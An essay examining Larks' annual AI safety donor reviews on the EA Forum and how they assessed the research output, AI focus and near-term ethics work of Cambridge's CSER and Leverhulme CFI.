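# Larks' annual evaluations of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

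## The reviews, the two centres and the method of evaluation

Larks is the pen name of a forum author who published annual reviews of AI safety research from 2016 to 2021. The reviews are mostly about existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the chance that it leads to human extinction or to a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Larks went through the field's organisations one at a time, summarised what their researchers had published, compared that with what each organisation had spent, and ended by deciding where to donate personally. Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which works on several kinds of catastrophic risk, including AI, had an entry from the first review. The university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which Larks calls "Leverhulme", studies AI and society and first got its own entry in 2019.

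All six posts appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. They came out towards the end of the year, when many donors decide what to give. Larks started in 2016 because a handful of charities were by then working on AI risk and nobody seemed to be comparing them. The closest thing to a comparison was a report by the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker, on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that does mathematical research on AI safety. Larks complained that the report didn't compare MIRI with any other organisation, and found it painful to read its list of conflicts of interest, which included shared housing and dating among colleagues. By 2019 the survey had grown to cover eighteen organisations and three grantmakers.

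Larks has a background in institutional investment and was starting work at a new hedge fund when the 2018 review came out. Larks had also been a summer fellow at MIRI under its earlier name, had once applied for a job at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and in 2018 counted people at CSER and most of the other groups as personal friends. That year Larks advised readers worried about bias to give extra weight to the groups where Larks had no friends, which did not include CSER. By 2021 Larks had more conflicts of interest and could not disclose them all, so Larks told readers to assume one for every organisation under review.

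Larks's investing background shaped the reviews. Larks compared the job to that of a securities analyst and to that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. The reviews were for donors who had no inside access, had ignored the field all year and wanted to be about as well informed as possible without interviewing researchers. Larks worked mainly from public documents, thinking that inside information tends to favour the people one already knows, whereas readers can check a published paper for themselves. Larks admitted that this approach missed anything that circulated only in private documents.

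### The two centres

The technology philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, the astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price founded CSER in 2012. It existed in little more than name until Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh built it into a working centre, which made its first hire in 2015. Catherine Rhodes was leading it when Larks wrote the 2019 review. The delay matters when reading the early verdicts, because in 2016 CSER was four years old but little more than a year past its first hire.

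CFI was founded in 2015, with Stephen Cave as its head. Larks gave CSER much of the credit for winning the £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust that funded the new centre, and called this good leverage of money if CSER was indeed responsible. But CSER had reported trouble hiring, and Larks worried that a second centre in the same city might have the same problem.

The two centres have stayed close, and their researchers write together. For instance, Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER and Cave of CFI co-wrote papers on the idea of an AI "race" and on the relation between near-term and long-term concerns about AI. This makes it harder to say which centre produced what. In 2018, when CFI had no entry, Larks put the paper on the AI race under "other research" and noted the CSER connection. In 2019, Larks listed the paper on near-term and long-term concerns under CFI, again noting that CSER researchers had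 taken part. Someone who reads only the CSER entries will therefore miss some of CSER's work on AI.

### How a review came together

Larks began by collecting the papers that each organisation's researchers had released over twelve months, from December to November, because a review written in December could not cover that month. Most papers had several authors, often at different institutions, and Larks mainly credited the first author's organisation. If an author had posts at both a university and an organisation working on existential risk, Larks credited the latter.

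Larks then read the papers and wrote a short summary and opinion of each one judged relevant, adding a topic tag such as "Strategy", "Shortterm" or "Other_Xrisk" from 2019. In 2016 Larks described asking how much a paper added to understanding of a given problem, and whether somebody unconcerned with safety would have written it anyway. Larks deliberately covered work on non-AI risks only briefly, which affects CSER more than most organisations, and for CFI summarised only what seemed most relevant. Both centres' entries therefore cover only part of what they published.

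Larks also asked organisations what they spent and how much they held in reserve, then sent them drafts of their own entries. CSER was on the list for the first review but could not read the draft because of its annual conference. It saw drafts in 2017 and 2018, and Larks named it again among those consulted in 2020 and 2021. CFI is missing from both later lists, so it apparently did not have the same chance to correct errors before publication. Organisations also had some influence over whether they were covered. FHI asked to be left out in 2017, and Larks gave it only a brief mention. In 2018 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university research groups including CSER, had its entry taken down after publication.

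Finally, Larks weighed output against budget and decided where to donate. There was no formula for this, because nobody can measure how far a paper lowers the risk from AI, whereas a stock analyst can look at profits and GiveWell at years of life saved. Larks wrote more than once of having failed to "reduce charity selection to a science" and of weighing the organisations subjectively. Larks published the donation decision in rot13, a simple letter-substitution code, so that readers could reach their own view first. CFI's 2019 entry contains no financial figures, so its output could hardly be compared with its budget.

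### What counted as output

Larks counted papers and gave almost no credit for outreach, for two reasons. Interest in AI safety had risen sharply, but it was hard to tell whose talks, meetings and lobbying had caused the rise, whereas papers name their authors. Larks also held that governments make technical policy by listening to experts, so no useful rule on AI would pass until leading machine learning researchers agreed that one was needed. Pressing governments directly could turn those researchers against the cause, much as campaigns against genetically modified food had antagonised scientists. Nuclear power was the only field Larks could think of where scientists had accepted strict safety rules fairly happily, and many of the people who first raised the alarm there were scientists themselves. Larks concluded that policy outreach to the general public probably did net harm.

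CSER did a lot of work that this rule leaves out. Its staff presented to the House of Lords, ran workshops, contributed to a European Union consultation on AI and built up contacts in China. Larks recorded these activities and in 2019 admitted to being unsure how to value them. Larks was firmer about workshops, arguing that a good one should lead to papers, which would then count. The rule disadvantages a centre that exists partly to advise governments, because the budget includes the salaries and travel behind the advice, while the advice adds almost nothing to the output counted. A group that only writes papers will look more efficient than CSER even if their research is equally good. Credit for outreach is hard to assign, which justifies uncertainty about its value, but leaving it out of the comparison comes close to valuing it at zero. Larks had an argument for doing that with campaigns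 aimed at the public, but it is much weaker for outreach to civil servants, who by Larks' own account consult outside experts before making technical policy.

Larks also gave past results much more weight than promise. This idea came from investing, where friends and specialists fund a start-up and the wider public invests once there are accounts to read. Larks thought a new research group should likewise depend on people who know it closely, and outside donors should wait for a track record. By 2019 Larks was contrasting this approach with that of funders around San Francisco, who in Larks' view backed clever individuals who "get it" and so risked overpaying good talkers and their own friends.

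This preference has mixed effects for a university centre. Academic publishing is slow, and in December 2016 CSER had no research on its website. It told Larks that it could not yet share several pieces that were in peer review. Larks urged it to post work before review finished, which is routine in computer science but less so in some of the other disciplines CSER draws on. Larks also gave credit for a paper only in the year of its release. When Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a large grant in 2017, mainly because of a 2016 paper, Larks declined to count that paper a second time. Under this rule, a centre that publishes in bursts will look weak in some years and strong in others, and Larks acknowledged in 2018 that timing might explain part of CSER's record. But the preference also helped universities, because academics routinely write papers. MIRI, by contrast, had posted much of its 2017 work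 as informal notes on a research forum, and Larks held off reviewing those until MIRI turned them into papers.

Larks' preference for technical work over strategy and policy writing probably mattered most for the two Cambridge centres. "Strategy" here includes questions such as how AI development might unfold, who will control it and how governments should respond. In 2016 Larks gave two reasons for valuing mathematical results. They signal quality to mainstream AI researchers, and they accumulate, since a new theorem seldom makes an old one useless, while a new overview article often replaces the last. Two years later Larks had a model of progress in which researchers identify interesting problems, solve them, and attract newcomers at both stages. The model excluded strategy work, except for pieces comparing technical approaches. Larks had found strategy papers helpful in earlier years,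 but fewer of them now changed Larks' mind, and by 2019 Larks also suspected that people drawn to the field would write them anyway.

That suspicion is hard to reconcile with the first review. In 2016 Larks had called strategy papers from FHI and from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small group with a mix of topics similar to CSER's, hard to replace, because nobody outside the safety community would have written them. Both views can be true if the community produces plenty of strategy work without being paid to, but Larks gave no evidence that it does. Larks also acknowledged the paradox of valuing the technical papers far more than the wordy ones while being, as a non-expert, much better able to judge the wordy ones.

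An interdisciplinary centre starts at a disadvantage on this scale, because its philosophers, lawyers and political scientists can write excellent papers of a kind that Larks had already decided to rate lower. Larks described CSER in 2018 as more focused on strategy than FHI or MIRI, and a year later described CFI as working mainly on near-term issues, meaning harms from present or imminent AI systems.

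Alex Flint, who had helped to review drafts of the first two posts, published a response to the 2020 review. Flint admired the work and approved of Larks' refusal to count papers mechanically. On strategy, Flint largely agreed with Larks that good work exists but that it is rare to read a piece that advances one's understanding. On policy, Flint thought talking to policymakers was useful but saw few compelling reasons to publish papers, which conflicts with Larks' practice of counting papers but not meetings. Flint disagreed most sharply about growth, arguing that more researchers and more papers would by default make deep work harder, just as companies and software tend to clog up as they expand.

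When a commenter defended strategy research as a way to see the field whole, Flint conceded that strategy was "pretty important" and that some early examples had been extremely useful, but said it was very difficult to do well. This is a better argument than the one about replaceability, and it supports a slightly different conclusion. If good strategy work is scarce and valuable, a donor should read each paper closely and pay well for the exceptions, because a general discount on the category would undervalue them. Larks did read the papers one by one, so the discount may have distorted the overall ranking of organisations more than the individual verdicts.

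### The end of the series

The 2021 review was the last. Larks later explained in a forum comment that the reviews had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and that it was never clear how many people they helped. They received plenty of upvotes (in late 2017 the first review was tied for the most upvoted post in the forum's history), but so did posts that took far less effort, and there was little other feedback. Asked whether donors had acted on the reviews, Larks said that some had reported benefiting, sometimes years later and usually without giving figures. The highlight was a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, though Larks knew of nothing Suleyman had done as a result. A reader from the funding platform Manifund offered to pay for reports on 2022 and 2023.

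A 2023 survey of active technical safety research partly replaced Larks' reviews. In it, Gavin refers to "the late Larks reviews" and explains that, unlike them, the survey is not mainly meant to direct donations. It groups work by research agenda, gives rough estimates of staff and money for many agendas, and points donors to specialist funds. It deliberately excludes governance research, on the grounds that such work gets attention anyway, and so omits much of what CSER and CFI do.

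## Assessing what CSER published and how much of it concerned AI

Over the years Larks complained that CSER published too little, that its work was hard to find, and that its researchers worked on many subjects far from AI. CSER had a good answer to the complaint about how little it published, and Larks stopped making it after 2018. CSER's work was indeed hard to find, which probably helps explain why Larks missed at least fourteen papers in 2018. The complaint about subjects far from AI is the best supported of the three, although CSER never set out to be an AI centre.

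### The missing research of 2016 and 2017

In the 2017 review, Larks recalled having criticised CSER the year before for producing no online research "over several years". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh replied in the comments that CSER had been doing research for only about a year at that point. Until the first researcher arrived, he had been the only employee, working part-time in a job split with FHI. He had spent that time raising money, planning research and organising lectures. He added that people new to the field could hardly get a paper through peer review within a year, and that the first two postdocs were only now starting to publish.

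Ó hÉigeartaigh was right about the dates, and Larks had in effect counted from CSER's founding in 2012. But a donor in December 2016 still had nothing from CSER to read. The criticism gave outsiders a fair reason to hold off giving, though it was unfair as a judgment of how hard CSER's researchers had worked.

By the end of 2017 CSER had a publications page, which Larks suspected was incomplete. Larks discussed three papers, all on decision theory. Yang Liu of CSER had written one on the sure-thing principle, the rule that if you would prefer an option whether or not some event happens, you should prefer it even when you don't know whether the event will happen. In another, Liu and Haim Gaifman proposed a simpler and more realistic theory of rational choice. Larks thought the foundations of decision theory a valuable topic for AI safety, but found it strange that neither paper mentioned CSER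 as a funder or an affiliation. This matters because a donor can't tell from such a paper whether CSER's money supported it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's reply did not address the omission.

In the third paper, *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and CSER's co-founder Huw Price argued that people who are still deciding what to do have no degree of belief about what they will choose. Larks doubted this, arguing that even someone undecided would take one side of a bet if forced to, and that the odds at which they switched sides would reveal a degree of belief. Larks also couldn't see a direct link to AI safety.

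In 2018 Larks connected a follow-up paper by Liu and Price with MIRI's "5-and-10 problem", in which an agent that reasons about its own behaviour can end up taking $5 when $10 is on offer. To design such an agent, one needs to know how it should think about a choice it has not made yet, which is close to what Liu and Price were asking. Larks admitted to not having appreciated this in 2017, so at least one of the early judgements that CSER's work had little to do with AI was too quick. Much of the new paper still seemed to Larks to rest on distinctions of terminology.

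### Fourteen papers that Larks missed

In 2018 Larks wrote that CSER had published more than in previous years, but acknowledged that some of it might be older work that had only just come out. Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then signing as executive director, confirmed this. He explained that most of the postdocs had started in mid-2016, finished their first papers during 2017 and sent them to journals. He said 2018 was therefore a better guide to normal output, and that 2019 would be higher. He added that setting up CFI had also taken up a lot of the leadership's time. Larks seems not to have replied in either thread, but from 2019 Larks included the date of the first hire when describing CSER and did not repeat the complaint about low output.

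Ó hÉigeartaigh also listed fourteen publications from the period that Larks had left out. Larks had written up eight, so the review covered well under half of what CSER's staff wrote or co-wrote. CSER had seen a draft of its entry and could presumably have sent the list then. Larks had no systematic way of finding papers, and told a reader that the method was a mix of organisations' websites, authors' own pages, citations, a newsletter and luck. A year later, Larks listed a paper on climate diplomacy by CSER's Luke Kemp but reported being unable to get a copy.

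The list is a very good answer to the charge of low output, but a much weaker defence of CSER's relevance to AI. By Ó hÉigeartaigh's own labels, only two of the fourteen papers were about AI, one on mapping different kinds of intelligence and one on aspects of AI progress that the usual measures neglect. Four dealt with farming or biodiversity, including the conservation of waterbirds and the spread of invasive species, and two more with brains and behaviour. CSER's researchers co-authored most of these rather than leading them, so the papers may have taken few of the centre's resources. Still, reading all fourteen would probably have made a donor worried about AI less inclined to give.

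### "Somewhat eclectic" research

Larks complained in 2018 that CSER's researchers chose a "somewhat eclectic" set of topics, which might make them less effective, and repeated the worry in 2019 in nearly the same words.

Only one of the eight works of 2018 was mainly about AI. It was a modification of the computer game *Civilization V*, by CSER's Shahar Avin and a collaborator, Shapira, that lets players research superintelligence. In 2017 Larks had declined to name the project because it might not have been public yet, and had not been optimistic about it, in keeping with a general distrust of popular outreach. After its release, Larks thought the media attention was less bad than expected. Martin Rees's popular book *On the Future* had a short passage on AI, but Larks thought the book treated many of its topics superficially.

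Three of the other works were about how science rewards or discourages risk. Adrian Currie argued that professional science favours cautious projects, while existential risk calls for creative ones. Larks found this mostly convincing but had two objections. There are so few professorships for the number of PhDs that young researchers have good reason to gamble, just as a long-shot stock option is worth more when the price swings widely. And some risks, such as solar flares, need diligence more than genius. Larks also noted that the argument favours many small grants to independent researchers over large grants to organisations, an awkward conclusion for a research centre to publish. Larks was less convinced by Avin's case for allocating some research funding by lottery. Larks expected the bar for entering the lottery to rise until it matched the old peer review standard, and thought that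 reforming all of science funding was a very indirect way to reduce existential risk.

The last of these objections is the best. A paper on science funding may be sound and may help the study of existential risk a little, but it can affect the risk itself only through several institutions that CSER doesn't control.

The eclecticism was deliberate, however. In late 2018 CSER described AI as one of four research areas, alongside biological risks, the global environment and the general management of extreme technological risks, and reported twelve new papers in six months. When a commenter asked Ó hÉigeartaigh which work best represented what CSER was aiming for, the first two answers were a new way of classifying global catastrophic risks and an exercise in which experts picked out twenty emerging issues in biological engineering. CSER's staff had presented the second at a meeting of the Biological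 Weapons Convention. Neither is about AI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted to do more of this kind of forecasting, particularly on biological threats. This breadth suits a donor who cares about all existential risks, but Larks was writing for donors who had mostly settled on AI, and for them the work on other risks dilutes CSER's output.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also pointed to work that Larks left out by counting only papers. CSER had written briefs on request for the House of Lords about the future impact of AI, forecasting in AI, AI safety and existential risk, and bioengineering. Three of those four subjects concern AI, a far higher share than among the papers, so CSER's AI work may have been more likely than its other work to take a form that Larks did not count.

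One paper led to a new parliamentary group. Natalie Jones, a Cambridge PhD student mentored by a CSER researcher, wrote with colleagues about how British policymaking could represent future generations, in a special issue that Currie edited. Larks had no time to review the paper properly but remarked that Parliament had since acquired a group of the kind it proposed. Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that CSER had helped Jones and a team of students set up the group and was now its secretariat. Larks had credited CSER with commissioning papers that might not otherwise have existed, which seems fair, but the parliamentary group is arguably the bigger result.

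In 2019 Larks summarised eleven works, three of them mainly about AI. Avin compared fiction, games, polls, workshops and other ways of introducing people to possible AI futures, and Larks thought the pros and cons Avin listed were generally accurate. The other two were Haydn Belfield's short introduction to malicious uses of AI and a paper by Avin and Amadae on machine learning in nuclear weapon systems, both mostly about nearer-term dangers.

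Some of the rest was still about human extinction. Kaczmarek and Beard argued that letting humanity die out would waste the sacrifices earlier generations made for us, which gives even people who think that possible future people have no claims on us a reason to prevent extinction. Larks called this clever, though most readers of the review would need little persuading. A second paper by Beard concerned the "repugnant conclusion", the claim that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small and very happy one. Some philosophers try to avoid this conclusion by ranking certain goods above any amount of ordinary welfare. Beard pointed out that the vast population might also have more of those higher goods, with enough ordinary misery to keep each life barely worth living.

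Other papers had less to do with AI. Tzachor wrote about replacing soya in animal feed. Larks could imagine a catastrophe in which this mattered, but thought that a looming soya shortage would show up in futures prices and attract private money anyway. Quigley argued that investors who own shares in every company should push them all to pollute less, because pollution by one company hurts the others. Larks objected that economists have long studied what happens when all the companies in an industry coordinate for mutual benefit, which is that they form a cartel and start by raising prices. This is probably the sharpest criticism Larks made of any CSER paper, and it comes from Larks' own professional field, but the paper's merits mattered little to a donor interested in AI.

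### More work on AI in 2020 and 2021

Larks wrote up ten CSER works in 2020 and tagged three as "Forecasting", three as "Politics" and one each as "Strategy", "Ethics", "NearAI" and "Capabilities". Six were mainly about AI. Two of those, a response to a European Commission consultation and a paper by Tzachor and colleagues on AI in the pandemic, were largely about near-term issues.

Belfield's paper on activism by AI workers was the one closest to Larks' own thinking. It reviewed the past successes of employees who had campaigned on how their work is used, then considered AI workers both as a community of experts, like scientists who advise governments, and as workers with bargaining power. Belfield concluded that on both views they were likely to keep significant influence. Larks thought this basically true and added that any grand success would have to come through convincing this same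 community. Larks also complained that Belfield had not discussed how to get AI workers to care about the right things. That question is outside the paper's scope, but the gap matters for Larks' purposes, since people who can block a military contract won't necessarily use the same power to slow down a dangerous training run.

Larks was less enthusiastic about a paper in which Avin and colleagues described role-playing games about the future of AI. Larks liked the idea, would have enjoyed taking part, and acknowledged that armed forces have found such exercises useful. But many of the lessons drawn from the games, such as the importance of cooperation for a good outcome, were not new and might have been built into the rules. This is a serious problem if the games are meant as evidence, because designers who believe that racing leads to disaster will tend to write a game in which it does.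 The objection has less force if the games are meant to train people or to produce scenarios that nobody had considered, but then Avin and colleagues would need more than a list of familiar conclusions to show that players learned something.

The third substantial piece was a survey by Beard and colleagues of methods for estimating the probability of existential catastrophes. They scored each method on four criteria and found that none did well on all of them. Larks noted the enormous spread among some published estimates, such as those for supervolcanoes, and wished that Beard and colleagues had named names when they alluded to "bad, or even discredited" techniques in the field. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published a reply, arguing among other things that an estimate depends on how bad an event must be to count as a catastrophe. Beard and colleagues then replied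 to Baum. Larks listed this second reply as a separate work and gave it one sentence, so a count of titles would credit CSER twice for one project. The survey is not about AI in particular, but anyone who estimates the risk from AI has to use some such method, so it is more relevant to AI than the papers on soya and waterbirds.

In the most technical of the ten, John Burden and José Hernández-Orallo proposed breaking down the risk from an AI system into how capable it is, how general it is and how much control people have over it. Larks noted that Burden had probably not yet started at CSER when writing it.

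In 2021 Larks summarised five works, all on AI, and called one excellent, the only CSER paper Larks described that way between 2017 and 2021. In that paper, Shin-Shin Hua and Belfield checked proposals for cooperation between AI companies against European competition law. OpenAI, for example, had promised to help rather than compete with any other company that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Hua and Belfield found that this could break the European ban on anti-competitive agreements, especially if the help came late in the race to build AGI and was between market leaders. Having made the promise on its own would give OpenAI only a partial defence.

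Larks agreed with the analysis but not with the authors' optimistic conclusion, arguing that a company would struggle to persuade a hostile regulator that the benefits of working with a rival outweighed the harm. Larks also suggested three responses the authors had not considered: staying out of Europe, counting on enforcement to be too slow to matter, and lobbying for weaker competition law. One author replied in the comments that the idea about slow enforcement might hold in some scenarios but not others. Their next paper would examine it, and the one after would argue against lobbying for weaker law.

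This was a policy paper, which Larks usually marked down. It probably did well because it was specific. Hua and Belfield took a promise that an AI company had made and showed how a particular law might stop the company from keeping it, a finding that a lawyer at the company could act on. The same year, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued more broadly that governments should build the capacity to monitor AI development. Larks gave no overall verdict on their paper, but noted that all the examples were near-term and that the real motive was presumably to prepare for AGI. That guess is reasonable, since a government that can't track today's systems is unlikely to notice a more dangerous one. But the link to existential risk came from Larks, and a less generous reader could have classed the paper as work on near-term issues.

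Larks gave one sentence each to two papers by Matthijs Maas, one on how AI may change international law and the other on regulating the effects of technologies rather than the technologies themselves. The fifth work, by Maas and Charlotte Stix, was about cooperation between people with near-term and long-term concerns.

### How much was about AI?

Sorting the works in Larks' CSER entries by their main subject gives the following totals.

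| Review | CSER works summarised | Mainly about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 | 0 |
| 2018 | 8 | 1 |
| 2019 | 11 | 3 |
| 2020 | 10 | 6 |
| 2021 | 5 | 5 |

The rise in AI's share is partly due to a change in what Larks covered. In 2018 Larks set out to mention work on other existential risks, except climate change, which already gets plenty of attention. By 2020 Larks only noted that CSER had done other work, which Larks had not read but people could find on its website. The work Larks covered in 2021 was all about AI mostly because of what Larks chose to read.

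CSER's work also really did shift towards AI. In 2020 it hired Burden, Whittlestone and Maas, who all worked on AI, and four of the five works that Larks summarised the next year had Whittlestone or Maas as an author. The shift depended on very few people, and by the time of the 2021 review Whittlestone was leaving for a policy organisation.

The early totals also leave out AI papers that CSER staff co-wrote but did not lead. The best known is a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, whose authors came from FHI, OpenAI and CSER, among others. Larks reviewed it under FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh called it a landmark that had changed the conversation. Larks thought it was a good introduction for policymakers, but that it hardly touched on existential risk and would mainly build credibility for later. The 2020 FHI entry also included papers with CSER co-authors, one on whether international AI governance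 should be centralised and another on warning signs of major AI progress.

Even so, AI's share of the papers looks low for the early years. In 2017 Larks estimated that a bit less than half of CSER's budget went to AI risk, but one paper out of eight in 2018 and three out of eleven in 2019 concerned AI. The 2019 share is about what one would expect if AI made up a quarter of the centre's work, and the 2018 share is lower. Joint papers and briefings for Parliament probably account for some of the difference.

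CSER did better on citations. In the 2020 review Larks quoted a count by Riedel and Deibel of citations to AI safety research from 2016 to 2020. In "meta" work, roughly everything that is not technical, FHI came first by a long way, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute second and CSER third. (Larks gave CFI third place too, so either the two centres tied or one of the entries is wrong.) Third place is respectable for a centre that had hardly any researchers at the start of the period, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that CSER contributed little on AI. But a citation is evidence only that another author found a paper useful to mention. Citation counts also favour older and introductory papers, and a single popular report with many authors can raise the counts of several organisations.

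Larks' last comment on the subject, in 2021, was harsher than the remarks about eclectic topics. Nuño Sempere had published brief evaluations that year of longtermist organisations, which aim mainly to improve the long-run future. Larks cited Sempere's suggestion that many CSER researchers were not really focused on longtermist work, and said that this was "also my impression". This is a separate question from whether their papers were about AI. A study of engineered pandemics can be longtermist without mentioning AI, and a paper on bias in hiring software usually isn't longtermist even though it is about AI. A broad remit would explain the pandemic study, but not why a centre for existential risk would have staff whose main interest lies elsewhere.

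The publications give Larks and Sempere some support. Connecting invasive species or unequal luck between generations to human extinction takes a long argument, and neither Ó hÉigeartaigh's list nor the papers' titles give one. Beard's work on extinction and Hua and Belfield's on AGI companies are evidence against their view. Larks did not name the researchers in question or say how many there were, so a donor could not tell whether "many" meant a third of the staff or most of them.

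## Assessing the near-term AI ethics work of both centres

Larks' general argument against spending AI safety money on near-term issues counted more against CFI than CSER. It works reasonably well as a rule for donors who care only about existential risk, but less well as a judgment of the Cambridge papers, some of which Larks dismissed in a sentence or two without addressing their main points. Larks softened the argument in 2021, and later events in Europe suggest that this change was right.

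### What Larks wrote about CFI

Larks made some early remarks on CFI's grant and hiring but did not mention the centre in 2017. In 2018 Larks reviewed Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper on the AI "race", in which they argued that talk of a race is itself dangerous. Larks had seen much of the reasoning before in work by Seth Baum, but the paper's case for openly challenging such talk instead of just avoiding it seemed new.

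In CFI's 2020 entry, Larks summarised eight works, tagged five of them "NearAI", and commented more warmly on the other three. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used an algorithm to find trends in AI papers, and Larks highlighted their finding that safety papers about a technique tend to peak after the technique does. Crosby and colleagues adapted animal intelligence tests for AI systems. Jess Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya examined the conflict between computer scientists' habit of publishing everything and newer worries about misuse. Larks noted that their focus was near-term but thought the principle clearly mattered for the larger problem too.

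Larks gave three of the five near-term works one sentence each and no opinion. They were about ethical principles for engineers, literary criticism applied to AI transparency, and focus groups on explaining AI to outsiders. The fourth, by Zerilli and colleagues, was about people who supervise an AI system and stop checking it because it is nearly always right. Larks explained the problem well, but "NearAI" is a strange label for it, because any plan that relies on people overseeing a more capable AI has the same weakness. In the same review, Larks took seriously OpenAI's attempts to let non-experts judge the arguments of better-informed systems. The fifth was Cave and Dihal's paper on the whiteness of AI, discussed below.

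Larks came closest to judging CFI as a whole when Whittlestone moved to CSER, remarking that she had probably produced some of CFI's best work. CFI had no entry in 2021, and Larks gave no reason. Larks instead listed a paper led by Cave under "other research", noting that CSER researchers had contributed.

### The argument against near-term work

In 2018 Larks generally thought it unimportant to fund work on near-term issues "unless there is some direct read-through to AGI safety". This is a sensible test for a donor worried about extinction. Over the next three years Larks gave several reasons for thinking that most near-term work fails this test or does harm.

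One of Larks' arguments was that the harms of near-term AI are limited or exaggerated. Larks wrote that self-driving cars would cause only local tragedies unless somebody hacked them all at once, and that their makers have good reason to prevent crashes. On unemployment, Larks argued that new technology has always created new jobs, and that an AI able to replace nearly everyone would more or less be AGI, at which point survival would be the bigger worry. Larks is probably right about cars, but the argument about jobs leaves out the period before AGI, when AI might displace people faster than new work appears. Neither point has much to do with CFI, since none of the eight works in its 2020 entry was about cars or unemployment.

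Larks also held that concerns about algorithmic bias are "essentially political". In 2018 Larks wrote more sharply that most of the discussion came from writers annoyed that systems learn from data and not from the writers' own moral views. Larks did see some connection to value learning, the problem of getting an AI to work out what people want.

In 2016 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a limit on scores that predict, for example, who will commit another crime. If two groups reoffend at different rates and the score is imperfect, it can't meet three common standards of fairness at once: that a given score means the same risk in both groups, that people who reoffend get the same average score in both, and that people who don't reoffend do too. Somebody has to choose between these standards, which supports Larks' view that the subject is partly political. But a system that simply learns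 from the data also makes this choice, without anyone noticing, so leaving it alone is not neutral.

Larks did not object to every near-term ethics study. In 2018 Larks called the Moral Machine experiment excellent. In this online survey, Awad and colleagues asked whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, and Larks applauded them for asking people about their moral intuitions instead of substituting those of programmers or politicians. Larks objected more to researchers who argued for their own values.

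Some people also defend near-term work as a way to introduce newcomers to the larger risks. Larks found this strategy "somewhat disingenuous" and thought it would put off people who could see that the near-term worries were bad ones. As an example, Larks cited a paper whose author had rejected weak arguments about unemployment and, on that basis, the precautionary principle for AI. In 2018 Larks had also doubted that expertise in near-term problems would bring influence later, because people stop thinking of a problem as AI once a narrow system has solved it.

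The charge of being disingenuous fits someone who privately cares only about extinction and talks about bias to get a hearing, but not a CFI researcher who thinks bias is important. Larks also enjoyed Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*, which starts with short-term problems and moves on to long-term ones, and thought it connected them well. Larks was interested, too, in Andrew Critch and David Krueger's suggestion that talking about near-term problems might be AI researchers' first step towards admitting that there are problems at all.

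Larks then argued that near-term worries lead to bad laws, citing GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and HIPAA (an American medical privacy law). Larks thought such rules had made many good things harder, including tracking the pandemic. But both laws make allowances for public health. HIPAA, for instance, lets hospitals report cases to health authorities without the patient's consent. Confusion about the rules may still have slowed people down, but Larks gave no evidence of how much. It is also hard to blame AI ethics for either law, since Congress passed HIPAA in 1996 and the EU adopted GDPR only a year after CFI's founding.

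Finally, Larks passed on someone else's explicit speculation that near-term ethics might work as a kind of "greenwashing". A company asked about long-term safety can reply that it agrees AI ethics is very important and is already working on privacy. This is plausible, but Larks named no company that had done it. The complaint is also about how companies might use the research rather than about its quality.

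Elsewhere in the reviews, Larks argued more convincingly that if making today's systems safe is profitable, companies will pay for it and donors needn't. This is persuasive for self-driving cars but less so for much of CFI's work, because companies have little reason to pay for criticism of their own products, though universities and ordinary research funders might.

### Four papers on near-term issues

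In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Cave and Kanta Dihal observed that robots, virtual assistants, stock pictures of AI and machines in films are mostly white, either in colour or in apparent ethnicity. They offered three explanations. The people who make these things are mostly white. Western culture associates intelligence, professionalism and power with white people. And white machines let white audiences imagine a life of leisure from which people of colour are missing, even as servants. Cave and Dihal argued that this could make prejudice worse and direct concern about AI towards the wrong risks.

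Larks replied that it would be about equally plausible, or implausible, to complain if robots were black, since "robot" comes from a Slavic word for forced labour. This is a fair challenge, because if critics would object to either colour, it is hard to see what designers should do. An experiment by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, published in 2018, gives Larks some support. Participants played a game in which they had to decide quickly whether to shoot, and they showed the same kind of bias against black robots as against black people. Making robots darker could therefore cause other problems.

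But the experiment also supports Cave and Dihal's starting point, that people see machines as having a race. Their third explanation is about servitude, so Larks' remark about forced labour raises a subject they had already discussed. A stronger objection would have been that they had little evidence that pictures of robots change how anyone is treated. For Larks' readers, it would have been enough to say that the paper has almost nothing to do with extinction.

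Larks was equally brief about two papers on AI in the pandemic. In the first, from 2020, Tzachor and colleagues at CSER and CFI argued that AI could save lives but that the rush to use it required "ethics with urgency". Larks complained that they mentioned fairness and privacy without really giving specific examples of AI going wrong, and suspected that they wanted a regulator to oversee new techniques. The lack of examples is a serious weakness in an argument for new safeguards, particularly in an emergency, when delay can lead to deaths.

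Larks' treatment of the second paper was less fair. In a 2021 *BMJ* paper, Cave and colleagues applied four standard principles of medical ethics to the use of AI in the pandemic: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy and treating them justly. Larks thought none of the harms they raised was significant compared with the pandemic. Larks wrote that if software could diagnose covid from the sound of a cough, some people's lack of a smartphone would be a poor reason to ban it.

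That is true, but Cave and colleagues argued that AI is more likely to help, even in a crisis, if the people who build and deploy it think about ethics from the start. They were not asking for a ban. Someone who notices that an app misses people without smartphones can offer them another test. Otherwise, health officials who rely on the app would also get a skewed picture of where the disease is spreading. Larks' point about scale still matters, since a careful process that takes months could do more harm than the app's flaws.

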